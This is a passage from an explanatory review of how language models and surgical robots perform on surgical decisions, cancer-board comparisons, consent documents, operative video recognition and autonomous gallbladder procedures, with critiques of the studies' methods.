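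That conclusion is too strong. The published averages imply that well over half of the first marks were yes, so the surgeons had far more yeses than noes to change. If three-quarters of the first marks were yes, which fits those averages, the surgeons changed about 10 per cent of their yeses and about 10 per cent of their noes. On safety, where the first marks were more evenly divided, they changed about 17 per cent of their yeses and about 12 per cent of their noes, so some imbalance remains.

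Surgeons who changed a mark may also have been deferring to colleagues rather than correcting a mistake they noticed late. The five surgeons agreed with one another only slightly more than chance, even after reading the reference answers. They moved towards the model's answer more often on questions such as how to treat low blood pressure, where it included details, like a low urine output, that they may have given too little weight at first.

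The surgeons only judged the answers, so the study can't show how they would have used the answers with a patient. No surgeon answered the 15 cases for comparison. The judges disagreed so much that a good surgeon's answers might also have scored well below 1.

### Other surgical tests

*How Well Does ChatGPT-4o Reason?* (Dietrich, De Pellegrin and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on three hand problems chosen because they have more than one accepted operation: arthritis at the base of the thumb, a broken wrist bone that had not healed, and carpal tunnel syndrome, in which a nerve is squeezed at the wrist. Thirty-four Swiss hand surgeons and 18 residents rated its answers from 1 to 5. The average scores for clinical relevance were 3.9 for carpal tunnel syndrome, 3.8 for the thumb and 2.7 for the wrist bone. Some raters found the advice too generic. The ranking deserves little weight, because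 the paper's summary lists the thumb as the weakest case, which doesn't match these scores, and the paper reports identical averages for two different sets of questions.

Models scored much higher on a surgical emergency. In head and neck reconstruction, surgeons may move a piece of tissue, called a free flap, from elsewhere in the body and connect it to a new blood supply. If a vessel blocks, they have a short time to save the flap. Holm, Berner and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based decision support in simulated free flap Re-exploration*, gave 30 invented cases to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Microsoft's Copilot. Four microsurgeons rated the models' recognition of the problem between 4.5 and 4.9 out of 5. Ratings of the models' advice on what to do next varied more, from 4.2 for Copilot to 4.9 for Gemini in the cases set after surgery. But each case described a single moment,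 and somebody had already checked the flap's colour and blood flow. The study therefore didn't test whether models could help staff notice a change, which is a large part of the job on a ward at night.

Newer models have been tested on the records of real patients with cholesteatoma, a growth of skin in the middle ear that can destroy bone. Surgeons often treat it with a mastoidectomy, which removes diseased bone behind the ear. In *Comparative performance of Gemini and DeepSeek large language models*, Işık, Baklacı and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 on 121 past cases. Four ear surgeons scored the models' plans against the operation each patient had received, with the most points for whether to keep the bony wall of the ear canal. Gemini averaged 76 out of 100 and DeepSeek 74. Their scores for aftercare, such as scans and antibiotics, were lower, at 68 and 62.

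Those scores are much better than the early results from weight-loss surgery, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. *The application of large language models in bariatric surgery* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Lopez-Gonzalez and colleagues in which GPT-4 chose the same operation as a Spanish hospital's algorithm for only 34.16 per cent of 161 patients. Picking at random among three operations would give about the same figure. Another Spanish group gave ChatGPT scientific papers and still found only 25.8 per cent agreement across 283 patients. ChatGPT's choices followed worldwide surgical trends more closely than individual patients' needs.

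Neurosurgery has had a randomised trial with hospital patients, but it tested diagnosis rather than the decision to operate. Alyakin, Stryker and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing the scientific literature with vision-language models*, trained a model called CNS-Obsidian on neurosurgical journals. Residents who opened a chat about a patient got either this model or GPT-4o, without knowing which. CNS-Obsidian listed the correct diagnosis in 19 of 32 chats and GPT-4o in 25 of 38. The researchers describe their model as no worse than GPT-4o, but 70 chats are too few to rule out a large difference.

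The residents used the chatbot very little during the 92-day trial, although their service saw 959 consultations. Alyakin and colleagues suspect that highly trained specialists would rather have tools that reduce their workload than tools that help them decide, and that typing in the case was itself a burden.

### Comparisons with cancer boards

Hospitals often take difficult cancer cases to a multidisciplinary board, where surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and other specialists agree on a plan. Comparing a language model with a board is a demanding test because the board pools the knowledge of several fields.

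The most useful recent comparison for surgery is *Large Language Models as Decision Support in Breast Cancer Management* (Dindelegan, Poupel and colleagues, 2026). In July 2026, GPT-5.5 read summaries of 86 patients who had been operated on for breast cancer at a Romanian centre and made eight decisions about each. It agreed with the reference on 85.8 per cent of the surgical decisions: 93.0 per cent on lymph node surgery, 87.2 per cent on removing part or all of the breast, 82.6 per cent on reshaping techniques and 80.2 per cent on reconstruction.

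Agreement was 100 per cent on hormone treatment, radiotherapy and targeted drugs. This is hard to compare directly with the lower agreement on surgery, because the references came from different sources. For drugs and radiotherapy, the researchers took the reference from international guidelines, which they had also told GPT-5.5 to follow, and a breast surgeon confirmed it. For surgery, they used the operation performed. The summaries also left out the patients' wishes, so GPT-5.5 had to recommend for or against reconstruction without knowing whether the patient wanted it.

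A fairer method is to have judges mark both the board's plan and the model's. Asoglu, Kose and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)*, did this for 242 gynaecological cancer cases in Turkey. Two oncologists who did not know who had written each plan gave the board the top mark 71.4 per cent of the time and ChatGPT-5 56.8 per cent of the time. The average marks were closer, at about 94 out of 100 for the board and 90 for ChatGPT-5.

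The researchers also put every case to ChatGPT-5 three times on the same day. It gave the same main recommendation all three times in only 37.2 per cent of cases. In 23 per cent of the rest, the recommendation on surgery varied. The researchers did not test the board this way, and it might not have been perfectly consistent either, but a patient would reasonably expect a surgeon to give the same advice throughout the day.

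A high average score can hide frequent disagreement. In *Precision oncology meets Generative AI*, ChatGPT-5 averaged 0.901 out of 1 against a board's decisions on 99 stromal tumours of the gut, but its plan matched the board's perfectly in only 52.5 per cent of cases.

Models also score lower when they have to write a whole plan instead of answering set questions. *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Almeida, Borges and colleagues, 2026) tested several recent models on 72 real breast cancer cases and marked each plan against about 15 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the models tested, wrote those points after seeing the doctors' decisions. The best system, which used Claude Opus 4.8, scored 0.594 out of 1. An oncologist who checked ten plans from a system using Gemini 3.5 Flash found 15 wrong recommendations and 12 missing ones, and took an average of 1 hour and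 35 minutes per plan. A busy clinic would check less thoroughly, but if checking took nearly that long, the model would save the specialist no time.

The board's discussion is even harder to reproduce. *OpenTumorBoard* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) collected 611 cases from recorded meetings on YouTube. In one, someone proposed a second course of radiation for a man with prostate cancer, then withdrew the idea when the radiation oncologist pointed out how much radiation the patient had already received. The models had to simulate a whole meeting from a summary and slides. Another language model graded how well they matched the board's conclusions, and the best of the 14 models scored 2.78 out of 5.

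Only one of these groups tested models with a working tumor board. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* describes a trial with 17 patients and two small models that a hospital can run on its own computers. The board made its decisions before reading the models' advice. It changed its plan substantially for one patient, after a model's advice drew attention to an examination that nobody had yet done.

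The table sets the main studies side by side. The years are those in which the models came out.

| Study | Design | Human comparator | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leon and colleagues | 15 written heart surgery cases, five blinded judges | None; surgeons wrote the reference answers | o1 and four others, 2023–25 | Median 0.52 to 0.90 out of 1 |
| Dietrich and colleagues | 3 written hand cases, 52 raters | None | GPT-4o, 2024 | Relevance 2.7 to 3.9 out of 5 |
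| Holm and colleagues | 30 simulated failing flaps, four blinded raters | None | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Copilot, 2023–24 | Recognition 4.5 to 4.9 out of 5 |
| Işık and colleagues | 121 past ear operations | Operation performed | Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2, 2025–26 | 76 and 74 out of 100 |
| Lopez-Gonzalez and colleagues | 161 weight-loss surgery patients | Hospital's algorithm | GPT-4, 2023 | 34.16% agreement |
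| Alyakin and colleagues | Randomised trial, 70 chats about hospital patients | None; model against model | CNS-Obsidian, GPT-4o, 2024–25 | Correct diagnosis listed in 59% and 66% |
| Dindelegan and colleagues | 86 past breast cancer patients | Operation performed | GPT-5.5, 2026 | 85.8% surgical agreement |
| Asoglu and colleagues | 242 past gynaecological cases, two blinded raters | Cancer board, also rated | ChatGPT-5, 2025 | Top mark 56.8%, board 71.4% |

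### The surgeon's choice as the answer key

All the patients in the ear, breast and weight-loss studies had surgery, so these studies can test which operation a model would choose. For the woman with gallstones, however, the main question is whether to operate at all, and the studies provide very little evidence on whether a model would recognise someone who should not have surgery. A model that recommended surgery for everybody would not be marked down for it.

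The operation a patient received may also not have been the best one. Of the 121 ear patients, 22 had a complication of the disease or the surgery, but the models were still graded against the operations those patients had received. A model that disagreed with the surgeon might have been wrong, or its proposal might have been as good or better. None of the studies followed patients to find out. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, which found 60 to 70 per cent agreement with a liver and pancreas cancer board, says that boards' decisions also partly reflect local habits and are not the only correct answer.

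Agreement is limited when more than one operation is acceptable. If three operations are equally good for a patient and two excellent surgeons each pick one at random, they will agree only a third of the time, whereas they will always agree if only one operation is acceptable. A perfect model would show the same drop in agreement from cases with one acceptable operation to cases with three, even though its judgement was equally good in both.

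### Do models fail on unusual cases?

Many papers conclude that models handle standard cases well and do worse when a patient needs an individual plan. The Stanford results broadly fit this, as does a Greek study of 599 gynaecological cancer cases, *Discrepancies Between MDT Recommendations and AI-Generated Decisions in Gynecologic Oncology* (Pergialiotis, Thomakos and colleagues, 2026). In that study, the odds of a major disagreement between ChatGPT-5 and the board were 2.79 times as high when the cancer had come back. But its record-keeping is a worry, because the paper dates the test to March 2025, months before OpenAI released that model, and the listed tumours add up to only 562.

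Agreement should fall anyway when several plans are acceptable, so better evidence would be the model getting worse on cases where the doctors do not. Asoglu and colleagues come closest to showing this. ChatGPT-5's average mark fell from 91.2 for cancer of the womb lining to 84.2 for rare tumours, while the board's marks hardly varied between tumour types. This is modest evidence, because there were only 15 rare tumours, but it does point to a real weakness. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, by contrast, found that the model and the board tended to depart from guidelines on the same patients. Only 1 of the 30 cases combined a major departure by the model with full adherence by the board.

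Other results go against the claim, and the number of treatment options left seems to matter more than how ill the patient is. The ear surgery models planned repeat operations, where scarring has distorted the anatomy, no worse than first operations. DeepSeek did better on patients with complications or other illnesses, perhaps because severe disease leaves fewer sensible options. The breast cancer plans that Almeida and colleagues tested scored highest for stage I disease (0.545) and lowest for stage III (0.441), but plans for stage IV, the most advanced, scored almost as high as those for stage I.

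Wang and colleagues compared 250 doctors with MedGPT Clinical Explorer, an agent built for medicine, on the same complicated lung cancer cases. The agent's plans scored 32 points higher on a 100-point scale than those of doctors working without it. Several of the researchers work for the company behind the agent. The score also rewards plans that spell out alternatives and the conditions for each, and doctors may know more of these than they write down. Still, none of the cases had a standard answer, and models are supposed to struggle with such cases.

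The claim is therefore too broad. Models have done badly where the right choice depended on an exact measurement, as with the valve ring, or on unusual physiology. They may also appear to do badly when the summary omits the deciding facts, such as the patient's wishes or what the surgeon saw on the scan. Newer models may fix the errors involving measurement and physiology, but a person or another system would still need to collect the facts missing from the summary.

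### Consent as a separate task

Even a well-chosen operation needs the patient's informed consent, and models can help explain the procedure. Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, describe a study in which ChatGPT-3.5 described six procedures more completely and accurately than the surgeons' own documents did. In another, GPT-4 rewrote consent forms from 15 American medical centres and lowered the median reading level from that of a university student to that of a pupil of about 14.

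Simpler forms can describe risks less well. In a Korean study, a language model shortened the sentences in information about liver surgery, but reviewers gave its descriptions of the risks lower marks. A chatbot may also give a plausible-sounding figure for a patient's own risk, which ought to come from a prediction model that researchers have tested on similar patients. None of the studies of AI-written consent documents showed that patients understood more or made better decisions.

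People may consider consent valid when AI leads the discussion, yet be dissatisfied with the discussion itself. In a British randomised study, participants read a scenario describing a consent discussion. When the scenario attributed the discussion to AI, 87.6 per cent considered the consent valid but only 59.5 per cent were satisfied. More than 93 per cent were satisfied when it attributed the same discussion to a junior doctor or a surgeon. Patients facing an operation might respond differently from people reading a scenario.

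Koliou and colleagues conclude that AI cannot establish whether a patient is able to decide or is deciding freely. A frightened man may repeat every risk correctly yet agree only because his family wants the operation. A surgeon might notice him looking at his daughter before each answer and ask her to wait outside.

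## Following an operation on video

Surgeons operate mainly by sight and touch. In keyhole surgery, a camera inside the body sends a picture to a screen. A multimodal model can receive the same picture, but it can't feel the tissue.

A system that guides a surgeon must first recognise what the video shows. To warn a surgeon who is about to cut too early while removing a gallbladder, for example, it has to recognise the scissors, the tube between the blades and the movement that comes before a cut. It also has to know the stage of the operation, because the same cut may be correct a few minutes later. A robot that acts on the video needs all of this information too.

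The main safety check in this operation concerns which tube to cut. The gallbladder empties through a short tube, the cystic duct, into the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the bowel. The surgeon has to cut the cystic duct and the gallbladder's artery but leave the main duct alone, and inflammation can make the two ducts hard to tell apart. Before cutting either structure, the surgeon should therefore obtain what is known as the critical view of safety, which has three conditions:

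1. The surgeon has cleared the fat and scar tissue from the triangle between the ducts and the liver.
2. The lowest part of the gallbladder is free of the liver, so that the surface behind it is visible.
3. Two structures, and only two, enter the gallbladder.

### Seventeen models and seven operations

*How to "train" a surgeon?* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests how much general-purpose models understand of such scenes. Its test, SurgKnowBench, combines 11 public datasets covering seven procedures, including gallbladder removal, gastric bypass and cataract surgery. The paper evaluates 17 multimodal models without training any of them for the task. Three of these already had extra medical training, and most of the others were free to download.

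The table compares the best score on each task with the score for always giving the commonest answer.

| Task | Best model | Commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the instruments in view | 26.1% | 13.5% |
| Mark where an instrument is | 22.7% | 0.0% |
| Name the actions | 27.1% | 17.6% |
| Describe instrument, action and target together | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Name the stage of the operation | 24.8% | 29.9% |

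The stage score is the share of correct answers. The others are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, as in the study of electronic consultations. For instruments, actions and full descriptions, the researchers calculated F1 for each type and then averaged across types, so a model can't score well by recognising only the common types.

The best models could name some instruments, but they almost never gave a full and correct description of an action, such as a grasper pulling back the gallbladder. Results also varied widely between operations. The best score for naming instruments was 48.1 per cent in hysterectomies but only 5.5 per cent in operations on the pituitary gland through the nose. The models with medical training had no consistent advantage.

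The models' result for naming the stage of an operation probably looks worse than it is, because Zhang and colleagues gave them a single image for this task, as for most others. A surgeon in the middle of an operation remembers the previous ten minutes, and might also struggle to name the stage from one picture, though no surgeons took the test. But a published system built for the purpose named the stage correctly 92.3 per cent of the time on one set of gallbladder videos, where the best of the 17 models reached 40.1 per cent. That system had trained on labelled surgical video, and its developers tested it under different conditions.

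### How 71 per cent accuracy can mean no skill

To assess the critical view of safety, the models were given one or more images from each of 96 stretches of gallbladder surgery and scored each of the three conditions from 0 to 2. Three models matched the human raters' scores 71.2 per cent of the time, the same rate you would get by always giving the most common score for each condition.

Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

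kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the model and the raters would agree if each gave their usual mix of answers at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

In a simplified example, the raters consider a single condition met in 29 of 100 operations and not met in 71. Model A answers "not met" every time. It agrees with the raters in 71 cases, but its chance agreement is also 1.00 × 0.71 = 0.71, so its kappa is (0.71 − 0.71) ÷ (1 − 0.71) = 0.

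Model B answers "met" for 30 operations, 15 of them correctly, and "not met" for the other 70, 56 of them correctly. Like Model A, it agrees with the raters in 71 cases, but its chance agreement is (0.30 × 0.29) + (0.70 × 0.71) = 0.584. Its kappa is (0.71 − 0.584) ÷ (1 − 0.584), or about 0.30. Although the two models are equally accurate, only Model B has some ability to tell a safe view from an unsafe one.

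The three models with 71.2 per cent accuracy all had a kappa of 0. The study used a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, but a model that always gives the same answer still scores 0. The highest kappa among the 17 models was 0.08, and the model that achieved it was right 31.6 per cent of the time.

GPT-4o-mini made the opposite mistake, often marking conditions as met when the raters had given low scores. Its accuracy was 15.6 per cent, about half what random guessing would achieve. During an operation, this error would be more dangerous than always answering "not met", which is useless but wouldn't encourage anyone to cut.

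### A surgical library and visual tools

Trainee surgeons read textbooks and watch recorded operations, so Zhang and colleagues next tested whether models could improve by looking things up. They built a searchable library of textbooks, guidelines, narrated teaching videos and past cases, and added a visual tool that outlines the separate objects in an image without naming them. They then tested sixteen of the models on 952 cases, most of them chosen for their difficulty, in a set-up called SurgAgentGym.

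Fifteen of the 16 models got better at naming instruments. All 14 of the freely available models got better at naming actions, while GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse. Even the best score for actions, 27.6 per cent, was below the 30.0 per cent that a model would get on these cases by always giving the most common answer. The models did not improve consistently on the safety check or at rating the surgeon's skill.

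Some of the improvement may come from the choice of cases. The researchers picked ones that a panel of freely available models had failed, so those models had little room to do worse and almost any change in the instructions might have helped them. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were not on that panel. A second comparison avoids this problem because five of the freely available models received the same instructions with and without the tools. The tools raised their scores by 1.4 to 9.7 percentage points for instruments and by 4.6 to 26.2 points for actions, so access to the tools does seem to help.

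The tools also caused some of the failures. In the action-naming task, the visual tool found nothing usable for GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 at least 90 per cent of the time. Without tools, GPT-4o-mini recognised holding, the most common action, in 76 per cent of the cases where it occurred, but with tools it recognised only 7 per cent. On the safety check, reading a guideline sometimes led a model to abandon a correct interpretation of the image.

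### Stronger models and a small detector

The only proprietary models in the study were GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are small, cheap versions of their makers' products. The study therefore can't show how well the strongest general-purpose models follow an operation.

Skobelev, Fithian and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study in Surgical AI*, tested several stronger models on naming the instruments in an image, one of the simplest tasks and one a system must be able to do before it is ready to guide an operation. The researchers came mainly from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business and the Surgical Data Science Collective, a nonprofit that collects surgical video. Their main dataset contained 67,634 images from 66 operations at the base of the skull, with 31 types of instrument. Naming the instruments doesn't take a specialist's skill. Three people with no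 clinical experience labelled the images after seeing descriptions and examples of the instruments, and reviewers had to correct the labels on fewer than 10 per cent of the images.

The researchers compared general-purpose models with YOLOv12-m, a model built specifically to detect objects in images. It has 26 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about a thousandth as many as Google's Gemma 3 27B. They repeated the test on public videos of gallbladder removal, which involve only six types of instrument. The table shows how often each system named every instrument in view and no others.

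| System | Skull-base surgery | Gallbladder removal |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-m, trained on the task | 54.7% | 81.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B, trained on the task | 51.1% | 83.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Not tested | 69.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not tested | 66.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not tested | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Not tested | 32.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not tested | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 14.5% | Not tested |
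| Gemma 3 27B, no extra training | 9.8% | 6.9% |
| Always the commonest set | 13.4% | 34.8% |

On the skull-base operations, 19 freely available models did no better, or barely better, than guessing. The small detector beat all of them and the version of Gemma trained on the same operations. But the detector had the advantage of learning from images with a box drawn around each instrument, while Gemma's images came with only a list of the instruments present. Another small network trained on the lists alone scored 39.6 per cent, well below Gemma. On the gallbladder videos, the trained Gemma was slightly ahead of the detector. So the study is good evidence that training on surgical images helps, but weaker evidence that small purpose-built systems are inherently more accurate. Small systems are much cheaper and faster to run, which would be useful during an operation.

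The gallbladder results also show how risky it is to judge general-purpose models by the free ones. With no special training for the task in either model, Gemini 3 Flash was right ten times as often as Gemma. But GPT-5.4 did worse than it would have by always giving the most common answer. Missing one instrument out of three counts as a complete failure, so GPT-5.4 may have recognised a good deal more than its score suggests. The scores could also be too high, because the gallbladder videos are public and may have been in the models' training data. The researchers could not check this with the skull-base videos, which are private, because testing a proprietary model would have meant sending them to an outside company.

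Chicago Booth's own account of the study, *Why AI Can't Yet Perform in the Operating Room*, claims that massive amounts of general data weaken a model's ability to recognise instruments. The study did not test that claim. Among the models tested, larger ones tended to do slightly better.

### Why surgical data are scarce

Hospitals produce millions of hours of surgical video a year, according to Skobelev and colleagues, but little of it is available for training. Privacy law restricts sharing. Busy staff have little reason to prioritize recording, and surgeons may not want others to see their imperfect work, as Chicago Booth points out. Someone also has to label the recordings. People without medical training can label instruments, but judging whether a view is safe takes a surgeon's time. A radiologist's scan normally comes with a written report that a model can learn from, but most surgical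 video does not. Many datasets offer only fixed lists of labels, which, according to *SurgΣ* (2026), miss the more complex interactions in an operation.

In the skull-base videos, for example, one instrument, the aspirating dissector, appeared in 88 training images and 2,319 test images. When Skobelev and colleagues increased the number of trainable parameters in Gemma, its accuracy reached 98.6 per cent on the training images but stayed below 40 per cent on images from new operations. (The 51.1 per cent in the table came after longer training.) They conclude that surgical AI needs more and better data rather than bigger models. The Surgical Data Science Collective exists to gather such data, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and the study didn't measure how much accuracy would rise with more operations. Still, the explanation fits the results. On the gallbladder videos, where the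 training and test operations were more alike, the same increase in parameters raised accuracy on new operations to 85.1 per cent.

### Models trained on surgical video

Teaching videos offer a way around the shortage, because a surgeon explains what is happening on the screen. In *SUREON*, Perez, Rau and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn the commentary on 2,191 such videos into about 76,000 questions and answers for training. Most of them work for Intuitive Surgical, which makes surgical robots. They also produced a test of 340 questions from 69 types of procedure, which six surgeons checked. They had discarded the questions that other models could consistently answer without the video.

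| | With video | Without video |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 64.9% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.2% | 31.8% |
| SUREON-VLM, trained on surgical video | 48.2% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.8% | 25.8% |
| Random guessing | 14.6% | 14.6% |

The surgeons clearly outperformed every model, but the differences among the three models could be due to chance. All three models did much better with the video, so they were using it. But even after the filtering, Gemini answered almost a third of the questions correctly without it, probably from clues in the wording and its knowledge of how operations usually go. *SurgCheck* (2026) tests for the same weakness with questions reworded to give fewer clues. One small general-purpose model's accuracy fell from 28.1 to 24.6 per cent on the reworded questions.

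The surgeons were right 96.5 per cent of the time when describing an action, but only 35.1 per cent when giving the reason for it. The correct answer came from the surgeon who had narrated the video, and a surgeon from another specialty might not know the narrator's reason or might see a different one. Marking a model against the operation that a patient happened to receive has the same problem.

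Training on surgical video made a bigger difference to recognising the stage of a gallbladder operation. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small general-purpose model, scored 17.0 per cent on this task. SUREON-VLM, a version of it trained on surgical video, scored 55.3 per cent from single images, compared with 47.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36.0 for GPT-5.1. Its score rose to 78.9 per cent when it was given a short clip, which supports the suspicion that single images made the task harder for the models in SurgKnowBench. More training data did not always help, as Perez and colleagues got their best results after discarding more than half of their original training questions.

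Progress on the critical view of safety is harder to judge. SUREON-VLM answered correctly about 78 per cent of the time on another set of gallbladder images, but Perez and colleagues report no kappa for it. Without a kappa, or the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer, we cannot tell how much of the 78 per cent reflects skill.

General-purpose models do best where an answer depends on knowing about surgery as well as seeing it. *SurgAtlas* (2026) presents a model trained on a 2,391-hour collection of surgical video. That model beat the general-purpose models on every broad type of question except why a surgeon performs a particular manoeuvre, where OpenAI's GPT-5 models led by about 10 percentage points. The general-purpose models did worse on open surgery than on keyhole surgery. Skobelev and colleagues found a similar split between surgical knowledge and interpreting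 video in a small extra experiment, in which language models answered written questions about pituitary surgery almost perfectly. That fits the better results on written surgical cases, where someone has already described the scene.

Without extra training, the general-purpose models tested so far are therefore poor at following an operation, though newer models have since come out. The results from extra training suggest that this weakness comes largely from the models' training data rather than from how they work. If developers obtained enough surgical video, the models could quickly catch up with purpose-built systems. The Chicago researchers instead propose using a general-purpose model to assign tasks, such as finding instruments, to small specialised models.

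The Surgical Data Science Collective hopes that surgeons will use AI to mark the important moments in recordings of their operations, so that they can review their work and compare techniques. A surgeon can correct a wrong label the next day, but a system used during an operation has to warn the surgeon about the wrong duct before they cut it.

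## Robots that operate

Elon Musk predicted that Optimus, the humanoid robot his company Tesla is developing, would be a better surgeon than the best human surgeons in three years, and "at scale." He was speaking to Peter Diamandis in a podcast interview released on 6 January 2026, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Predicts Robots Will Be Better Surgeons Than Humans* (2026). The Independent's *Elon Musk says AI surgeons will be better than humans in just three years* reports that he also thought it likely that there would then be "more Optimus robots that are great surgeons" than human surgeons of any kind.

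Three years from the interview is January 2029, though Fortune (2026) gives the date as 2030. Musk was talking about his own product, and his earlier dates for it have slipped. In 2022 he suggested production models might be available the following year, and in 2024 he said Tesla aimed to sell them in 2026.

In *Three Years to Redundancy* (Future Medicine, 2026), a surgical trainee describes laughing at Musk's forecast at first. The trainee argues that Musk has confused the rapid progress of robots in controlled industrial settings with the much slower pace of change in hospitals. If autonomous surgery arrives, the trainee expects it to come from machines built for a narrow job, not from humanoids.

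Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, told The Independent that the claim was "not credible". He said that people's bodies vary too much for anyone to program a robot accurately, and that it would take years to compare robots' results with surgeons'. The objection about time is harder to answer than the one about programming, which has lost some force because the newest surgical robots learn from recorded operations instead of following a program written for each situation.

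### Levels of autonomy

Researchers grade surgical robots from level 0 to level 5, much as engineers grade self-driving cars, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Gastric Cancer Surgery*. Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed a widely used version of the scale in 2017. The levels given for the examples below are approximate and unofficial.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Example |
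|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies the surgeon's movements | Controls every movement | Da Vinci, San Diego humanoids |
| 1 | Guides or steadies an instrument | Keeps continuous control | An arm that resists entering a forbidden area |
| 2 | Carries out a task by itself | Chooses and starts the task | Seoul appendix robot |
| 3 | Plans a series of tasks and carries them out | Approves the plan and can take over | SRT-H comes close |
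| 4 | Makes medical decisions during the operation | Supervises | None yet |
| 5 | Performs the whole operation | Nothing | None yet |

Most commercial systems are still at level 0, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*. The exceptions include machines that follow a surgeon-approved plan to cut bone, a target that stays still. Surgeons used the da Vinci, the most common robot for keyhole surgery, for about 3.15 million operations in 2025, according to Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*. Each of those operations still needed a surgeon at the console, so the number of "robotic" operations doesn't measure how many surgeons robots have replaced.

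### SRT-H and the eight gallbladders

In July 2025, researchers from Johns Hopkins University, Stanford and the company Optosurgical published SRT-H, a system that could carry out part of a gallbladder removal without anyone moving the robot (Kim, Chen et al., 2025). They tested it on gallbladders from dead pigs, using the arms of a da Vinci robot. SRT-H closed the cystic duct and artery with clips, then cut between the clips. Surgeons free the duct and artery from the surrounding tissue before this phase, so the system did not have to obtain the critical view of safety.

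SRT-H has two models, one above the other. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains how they work together:

1. Every three seconds, the upper model takes the five latest pictures from the camera that shows the surgical field. It predicts the next step, such as "place second clip on left tube".
2. It also predicts whether the robot needs to correct itself. If so, it chooses one of 18 kinds of correction, such as "move right arm to the right".
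3. The lower model receives either the next step or the correction, along with pictures from the main camera and from two small cameras on the robot's wrists. It produces about two seconds of movement.

Both models learned by imitation. People guided the robot through the phase's 17 steps on 34 pig gallbladders while a computer recorded the images and arm movements. The reported number of short demonstrations ranges from 16,000 to the 18,000 in *ImitateCholec*, the published dataset. In some demonstrations, the person deliberately put the robot in a bad position, such as one that follows a missed grasp, and then showed how to recover.

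The researchers then tried SRT-H on eight gallbladders that it had not trained on. It completed all 17 steps on all eight, and nobody had to correct it. People loaded new clips and swapped the clip applier for the cutter, which a nurse would normally do. SRT-H corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science. In one case, the clip applier had closed in on both tubes, and the upper model redirected it to a single tube.

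These corrections matter because small errors add up over a long procedure, as the project page for *SRT-H* (2025) points out. If a robot got each step right 95 per cent of the time, it would complete 17 steps without an error only about 42 per cent of the time. If it also noticed and repaired nine in ten of its errors, it would finish with no uncorrected errors about 92 per cent of the time.

The researchers also made a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon. They altered the instruments to prevent clipping and cutting, so that the surgeon and the robot could work on the same tissue. SRT-H moved the instruments less than the surgeon did, and more smoothly, but it was nearly 41 per cent slower. That might hardly matter if the robot worked alone, but if a surgeon has to watch it throughout, it takes up more of the surgeon's time than doing the job by hand.

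#### Instructions in words

Both models are transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, and the instructions that pass between them are in ordinary English. But SRT-H can't discuss a patient's symptoms or explain the risks of surgery, because the upper model learned only to choose from a fixed set of short instructions. The lower model contains DistilBERT, a small language model that converts an instruction into numbers but doesn't generate text. Using English lets a person read what the robot is about to do and replace the instruction with a spoken one.

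SRT-H's success and general-purpose language models' poor results on surgical video therefore have no bearing on each other. ZME Science reports that Axel Krieger, one of SRT-H's developers, told Reuters the work was a move towards robots that "truly understand surgical procedures". That description is generous, because SRT-H can perform only one phase of one operation. When the robot needed a correction, the upper model picked the right kind 70 per cent of the time, although it could try again three seconds later.

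More than 10,000 da Vinci robots are already in hospitals, so if software like this became safe enough, many hospitals would not have to wait for new machines.

### The San Diego humanoids

A year later, two operations in California attracted headlines that seemed to bring Musk's forecast closer, including ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) and The Next Web's *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time*. Both articles explained that surgeons had guided the robots, and The Next Web stated that human surgeons "drove every movement". UC San Diego's own headline, *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*, made this clear.

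*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) describes surgery on a pig using a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot about five feet tall. The robot held keyhole instruments made for human hands. A senior surgeon sat at a console with a headset that showed the view inside the pig, and moved the robot's arms by moving a pair of controllers. This is level 0 autonomy, the same as an ordinary da Vinci.

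Surgeons made the incisions and placed the ports, the short tubes through which instruments enter the body. No clip applier fitted the robot, so a person clipped the duct and artery with ordinary keyhole instruments. SRT-H had done that step by itself, though on dead tissue. UC San Diego announced, and ABC News repeated, that two humanoids working side by side performed one of the operations. But according to Liang and colleagues, the second humanoid held the camera and pulled back tissue only briefly in the first operation, and a human did most of the assisting in both.

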